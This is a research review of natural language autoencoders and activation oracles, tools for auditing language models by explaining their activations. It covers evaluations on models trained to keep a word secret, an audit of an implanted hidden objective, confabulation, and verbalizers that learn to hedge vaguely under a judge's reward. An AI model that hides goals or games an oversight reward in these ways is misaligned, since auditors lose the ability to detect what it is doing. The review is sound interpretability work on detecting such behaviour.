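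General measures of usefulness can hide differences between the things an auditor might look for. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing tracked several of these things separately. They trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations, using four versions of the recipe with three random seeds each. The baseline gave the verbalizer a single activation. The other versions supplied activations from 28 layers, added a weighted mix of activations from earlier positions, or sometimes used averages over up to 256 tokens.

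The evaluations included the following:

- Secret words: The researchers used models that others had trained to keep a word secret. A judge read an explanation and had three guesses at the word.
- Injected concepts: They added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the model's activations and checked whether the explanation mentioned it.
- Mathematics: Qwen answered problems without writing out any working, and a judge checked whether the explanation named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.
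- Hints: Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading mark beside one of the options. The judge estimated from the explanation whether the mark had caused the error.
- Latent knowledge: The judge inferred facts that Qwen itself reports poorly, such as a blogger's age or the period in which a book was written.

Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. The reconstruction reward kept rising after that, but the evaluation scores diverged. Scores for secret words and injected concepts continued to improve for most of the run, scores for hints and bloggers' ages stayed flat, and scores for mathematics and historical period declined.

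Lek and colleagues also found that separation levelled off after about 200 updates, which suggests that much of the gain in informativeness comes early. The best stopping point depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know how a model solved a problem might do better with an early version of the NLA, while one searching for a hidden word might prefer a later one.

### Why some scores stop improving

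Neither longer training nor changes to the recipe affected the scores for hints and bloggers' ages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of the information may be missing from the activations. Even Claude Opus 4.8, reading the full text, was much worse at guessing bloggers' ages than at identifying the other attributes. For hints, they cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other tools didn't improve predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt, compared with using the transcript alone.

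For hints, however, there is evidence against this explanation. Denamganaï's linear probe detected a hint's influence in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, even though the NLA explanations revealed little of it. That experiment used a different model, different hints and a different token position, so the same might not be true of Qwen3-8B.

Other information may be in the activation but contribute too little to reconstruction to be worth including in the explanation. This fits the declines in mathematics and historical period, because the explanations at iteration 100 revealed more about both. With a limit of 150 tokens, later training could replace a useful remark about a method with text that reduces the squared error further. The declines could also come partly from worse writing, if the judge missed information that was still in the explanations.

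Finally, the objective may reward including some information that the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report. Bazzani and Mossing apply this explanation to secret words and injected concepts, where further training with the same objective might keep helping.

### Rewarding true claims

In Bazzani and Mossing's brief extra training for accuracy, which followed the usual 500 iterations, the judge was Claude Opus 4.8. It saw the source text, four continuations of it and the eight explanations in each GRPO group. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, which changed the reward by

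0.0213 × (s − 5) ÷ 4

A score of 9 was therefore worth as much as reducing the reconstruction error by 0.0213. The researchers chose this weight so that the judge's scores would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The judge's instructions gave high credit to specific, correct claims, almost none to vague ones, and a heavy penalty to invented details. Claims that the judge couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, did not affect the score. This scoring might still slightly discourage uncheckable claims, because they take up space that checkable ones could use. Lek and colleagues have a related concern that supervision from the source text would pull explanations away from what the activation alone reveals.

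The short final phase improved accuracy while raising the explanations' vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6, whereas supervision throughout training had made them much vaguer. For example, one source text was a listing for an indie music compilation. The baseline NLA described a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", which was partly invented. The NLA with supervision throughout wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements", which is harder to fault but gives a reader very little information.

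A verbalizer that can't recover a detail from the activation can avoid the penalty for a wrong guess by leaving the detail out or hedging. Suppose a specific guess scores 8 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, while a vague statement always scores 4. If the guess is right a quarter of the time, it averages 3.5, which is less than the vague statement scores. Over hundreds of iterations, this small difference can train the verbalizer to be consistently vague. In a brief final phase, the verbalizer starts with specific explanations, and training has less time to make them vague.

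*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) takes a different approach to reducing false details. It trains a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation, then uses preference optimization (training the model to favour better outputs over worse ones) to emphasize the content that matters. People can check the reconstructed text before using it to answer questions, but the text is a guess at the input, not a description of the model's state.

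### Why reports of confabulation disagree

Three teams measured false or unsupported claims over the course of ordinary NLA training and reached apparently different conclusions.

| Study | Target models | How the judge treated claims | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models | Checked claims about the source text | False claims roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Labelled each supported, contradicted or unsupported | Confabulation up by as much as 11 points |
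| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Scored each from 0 to 1, with nonsense at 0 | Supported claims down from 21% to 7.6% |

The results for open models are closer to each other than they seem. In Zhang and Turner's control, the share of unsupported claims rose from 79% to 92.4%, or about 13 percentage points, which is only slightly more than the largest increase Lek and colleagues found. The rise looks dramatic because only 21% of claims were supported at the start, so a loss of 13 points removed almost two thirds of them.

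The judges' instructions may explain some of the remaining difference. If the writing gets worse, more claims probably become nonsensical, which lowers Zhang and Turner's figure even when the explanations contain no more invented facts. Lek and colleagues counted poor writing separately and excluded predictions about later text, some of which Zhang and Turner's judge may have marked as false. The two teams also used different warm-start explanations and test passages.

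Confabulation could also increase without any type of claim becoming less accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the source supported 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details. If an NLA's claims were half themes and half details, the source would support 44% of them at these rates. If training changed the mix to one quarter themes and three quarters details, that share would fall to 34%. Squared error can encourage such a change because a specific claim that is wrong but close can still reduce the error.

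The flat trend for Claude may be related to model size. Among the released NLAs, the confabulation rate was about 76% for the two largest target models and 92.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. But these figures come from finished NLAs for different model families, and they don't show how the rate changed during training. The Claude NLAs could also write much longer explanations.

A small model doesn't necessarily get worse from the start of training. Bazzani and Mossing found early improvement on Qwen3-8B, and their evaluations included the accuracy of claims about the text, so that accuracy presumably improved too. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models by using one judge to evaluate saved versions of a Claude NLA and an open NLA from the same stages of training.

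## Whether the explanations report reasoning or restate the input

Even if the source text supports every claim in an explanation, the explanation can be useless to an auditor who has already read that text and wants to know what the model is doing with it. An explanation can appear to reveal this when the verbalizer is only guessing or restating the input (text inversion), or when it is doing its own reasoning.

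Suppose a model has just mentioned modular arithmetic and is about to restart its calculation. A verbalizer that writes "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may have taken the topic from the nearby words and guessed the uncertainty. Quoting the input can also produce a good reconstruction score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of a passage and no explanation reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA given 12 activations at once reached about 0.8, and its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

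The verbalizer can also do its own reasoning. In Chalnev's arithmetic test, for example, it could have computed a product that the target model had not.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two older methods that insert a target model's activations into a second language model and ask it a question. Patchscopes usually needs no training, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations. In a typical benchmark question, the target model reads a country's name and the second model has to name the country's currency.

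A copy of Llama-3.1-8B given only the input text and the question was right 64% of the time, averaged over six kinds of question. LIT also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. When a model trained to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations passed its output to an ordinary copy of Llama, that copy also averaged 64%. This shows that rebuilding the text would be enough to match LIT's score, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

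To find out whether the answers drew on the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Verbalizers that had never seen the biographies got none of these details right. In the reverse experiment, where only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts, LIT's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, because each type had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer must have supplied the values because the target model had never encountered them.

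Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. Both halves of an NLA usually start as copies of the target model, so the verbalizer contains nearly all the information the target does. This makes it even harder to tell which of the two models the information in an explanation came from.

### Activation oracles on safety tasks

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes tests of the released oracles for Qwen3 models. About 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples involved identifying words near an activation, so the oracles had a lot of practice at text inversion.

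One test used pairs of problems, one of which lacked a necessary fact. For example, one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete problem and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle therefore read activations from the same words for both problems. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

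The oracle also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems. It kept giving 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. When tested on detecting whether a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer, it reached an AUROC of at best 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen swayed case ranks above a randomly chosen unswayed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored 0.77, though the researchers tested it on its own training data.

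On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered about as well, and sometimes better, without activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing the oracle without activations as a standard check, along with using tasks on which text inversion can't help.

The oracles did detect a "pirate" vector that the researchers had added too weakly to noticeably change the model's writing. An artificially added vector may be much easier to detect than the model's own uncertainty.

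### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

An explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict what the model would do if the circumstances changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system called CHIVE, working mostly from real conversations. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma did so in 1 of 30.

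A second language model then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. In some runs it could also request NLA explanations up to five times, for up to 32 tokens each time. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma.

| Model making the prediction | Conversation only | With NLA explanations |
|---|---|---|
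| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

Activation oracles and SAEs didn't help either, and the results were similar for Qwen3-8B.

The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They stated the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits and for 30% of the edits that had no effect. Adding the clues to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what a careful reader could already see.

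Individual explanations sometimes helped Opus predict Gemma's behavior and sometimes misled it. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The explanations contained no sign that Gemma distinguished such models from ones that can write, so Opus correctly inferred that a reminder about writing replies wouldn't change the recommendation. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying a default setting from elsewhere in the prompt. The explanations described famous streamers, which led Opus to predict wrongly that changing the default would make no difference.

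These results are good evidence that current NLAs add little when a strong reader can see the conversation and the cause is in the prompt. They are weaker evidence about cases like the hidden-objective audit, where training implanted the cause and NLAs did help.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs had contributed to Anthropic's investigations. They described the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies to two older Claude models, without giving the cause. For each case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the unexpected replies in Russian, Opus 4.1's first guess was the actual cause, faulty training data, in nine of ten attempts. The NLA may still have helped Anthropic choose between the possible causes.

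### Whether pressure changed the answer

The causes missing from the explanations may still be present in the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (2026), Sood found evidence of this for at least one kind of influence. Sood asked a Qwen model and a Gemma model survey questions with and without pressure, such as a sentence saying that most people had chosen option C. A simple classifier that read the NLA explanations identified the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but detected whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For pressure from supposed majority opinion, a linear probe on the same Qwen activations scored 0.86 on this second task, compared with 0.58 for the explanations. The probe's advantage was much smaller for the other kinds of pressure.

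Sood then added to each explanation a sentence saying whether the model had been swayed. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one. If information about the influence doesn't improve reconstruction, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it. But the reconstructor may have seen too few such sentences in training to be able to use them.

The hint test by Bazzani and Mossing, on which longer training brought no improvement, also separates the model's behaviour from the content of the prompt. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. They collected 438 cases in which Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and 438 in which it gave the same wrong answer either way. The misleading mark was in both groups, so an explanation that only mentioned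 it would not distinguish them. In Anthropic's similar evaluation, the only question was whether the marks indicated correct answers, which anyone can tell from the prompt.

### Mathematics without written working

Mathematics problems make it clearer what a description of hidden reasoning should contain, namely a method and intermediate values. In June 2026, Hu and Greenblatt had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B answer about 900 problems without writing any working. The problems came from contests for US middle-school and Hungarian high-school students. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the new problem five times, which slightly improved the answers. The released NLAs explained the activation at the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the explanations.

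In one of the best cases, Gemma correctly gave 2 as the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with wrong numbers such as 1.5.

Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The table shows what percentage of the explanations contained each kind of information.

| | Gemma, right answers | Llama, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, wrong answers |
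|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer appears | 84 | 78 | 47 | 38 |
| The answer stands out from other candidates | 42 | 44 | 0 | 10 |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

The explanations for Qwen were much worse. Hu and Greenblatt concluded that NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal this kind of reasoning.

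Hints of reasoning appeared far more often before right answers than before wrong ones. The models may have reasoned properly only on the problems they solved, or the verbalizer may have guessed the problem and the answer and then made up the steps between them, which is easier when the answer is right. The researchers therefore ran several controls.

- Invented explanations: Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statement and ten examples, without seeing an activation. The best of ten attempts led to as good a reconstruction as the real explanation, though a single attempt usually didn't. So the reconstruction score gives little reason to think that the real explanations contained reasoning.
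- Average activations: For Qwen, always guessing the average activation across problems gave a smaller error than the NLA, so the FVE was below zero. Much of this error came from a constant bias that could be corrected. Across versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average did better than all three NLAs, although Gemma's reconstructions did respond to the price.
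- Edited explanations: One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers edited this out and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6. Across 65 promising cases, however, such edits corrected 11 answers, and vectors from unrelated problems corrected 10.

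The last control suggests that Gemma often needed only some kind of push to reach the right answer. Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake without seeing the explanation. Only two of 763 wrong answers by Gemma had explanations that identified a specific mistake with reasonable confidence.

The NLAs may be only partly responsible. These models may do little hidden reasoning, and some of it may happen after the layer the NLA reads. In a small experiment, linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1".

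Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics test has a related weakness. A verbalizer that recovers the problem can score well by naming a suitable technique, whether or not the target model used it.

### Different secrets behind identical text

The strongest evidence against text inversion comes from an experiment that kept the text the same and changed the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of four open models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The researchers used the original model's NLA to explain each copy's activations, without retraining the NLA.

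At positions where all three copies of a model had read the same text, the explanations contained the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was identical and included none of the three words, and neither can the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the same verbalizer described all three copies.

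A secret word is easy to detect, though. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind tends to put a concept unrelated to the prompt into the activations, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Nothing seems out of place when an ordinary part of the prompt causes the behaviour. The secret words were also common words that the verbalizer had already learned, unlike the invented facts on which Li and colleagues' verbalizers failed. Torrielli and colleagues show that explanations can reveal something absent from the text, but naming a hidden word is much simpler than describing a line of reasoning.

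### What Qwen3-8B could not tell from the document

Bazzani and Mossing tested for facts that Qwen3-8B reports poorly, using 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three historical periods, and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed documents that gave the answer away. They had Qwen predict the age group, period or native language, either from the document or from NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations on that document. They repeated this with 32 wordings of the question.

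With almost every wording, Qwen did better with the explanations than with the document. The explanations therefore probably don't just copy the document, since a partial copy shouldn't help Qwen more than the complete text. But the verbalizer could have inferred the period from old-fashioned phrases that it recovered from the activation. Its training on descriptions of genre and style might have made it better at this than the original Qwen. To check, the researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text alone and see whether these help just as much.

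Claude Opus 4.8 could also find the information by reading the documents, and was much more accurate from them than Qwen was from the explanations. An auditor with access to a stronger model would have done better to have that model read the document than to use the NLA.

### What a decisive test needs

A test of whether NLAs report reasoning could follow the design of the secret-word experiment. Two versions of a model would read the same problem and solve it by different methods, and one verbalizer would describe both. The test would use two versions because a single model always computes the same activation from the same text, so the text alone could in principle account for everything in the explanation. Li and colleagues similarly suggest using inputs that the target and the verbalizer answer differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. Ideally,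 the difference between the versions would come from ordinary training, since deliberately implanted differences may be unusually easy to detect.

Researchers would also need to establish which method the model used on each problem without relying on the NLA. In one of Hu and Greenblatt's problems, 12 boys and 3 leaders need 3 bottles of water each, and Gemma has to find the total. Gemma correctly answered 45, and the explanation mentioned 15, the number of people. If Gemma added the people first, changing its internal representation of 15 to 16 should change the answer to 48. If the answer stays at 45, the verbalizer may have done the addition itself.

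The explanations would then have to do better than a strong reader's guess from the text, the verbalizer's output with no activation, and its output with the other version's activation.

Finally, researchers would have to test whoever grades the explanations. Sood showed pairs of explanations to a language model judge. In each pair, one explanation came from a case in which pressure had changed the answer and the other from a case in which it hadn't. Sood had planted the same unusual word in every explanation from the cases where the answer changed, so a judge that noticed the word could have sorted every pair correctly. This judge was right only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. When a judge like this finds no reasoning in an explanation, it may have missed reasoning that was there.
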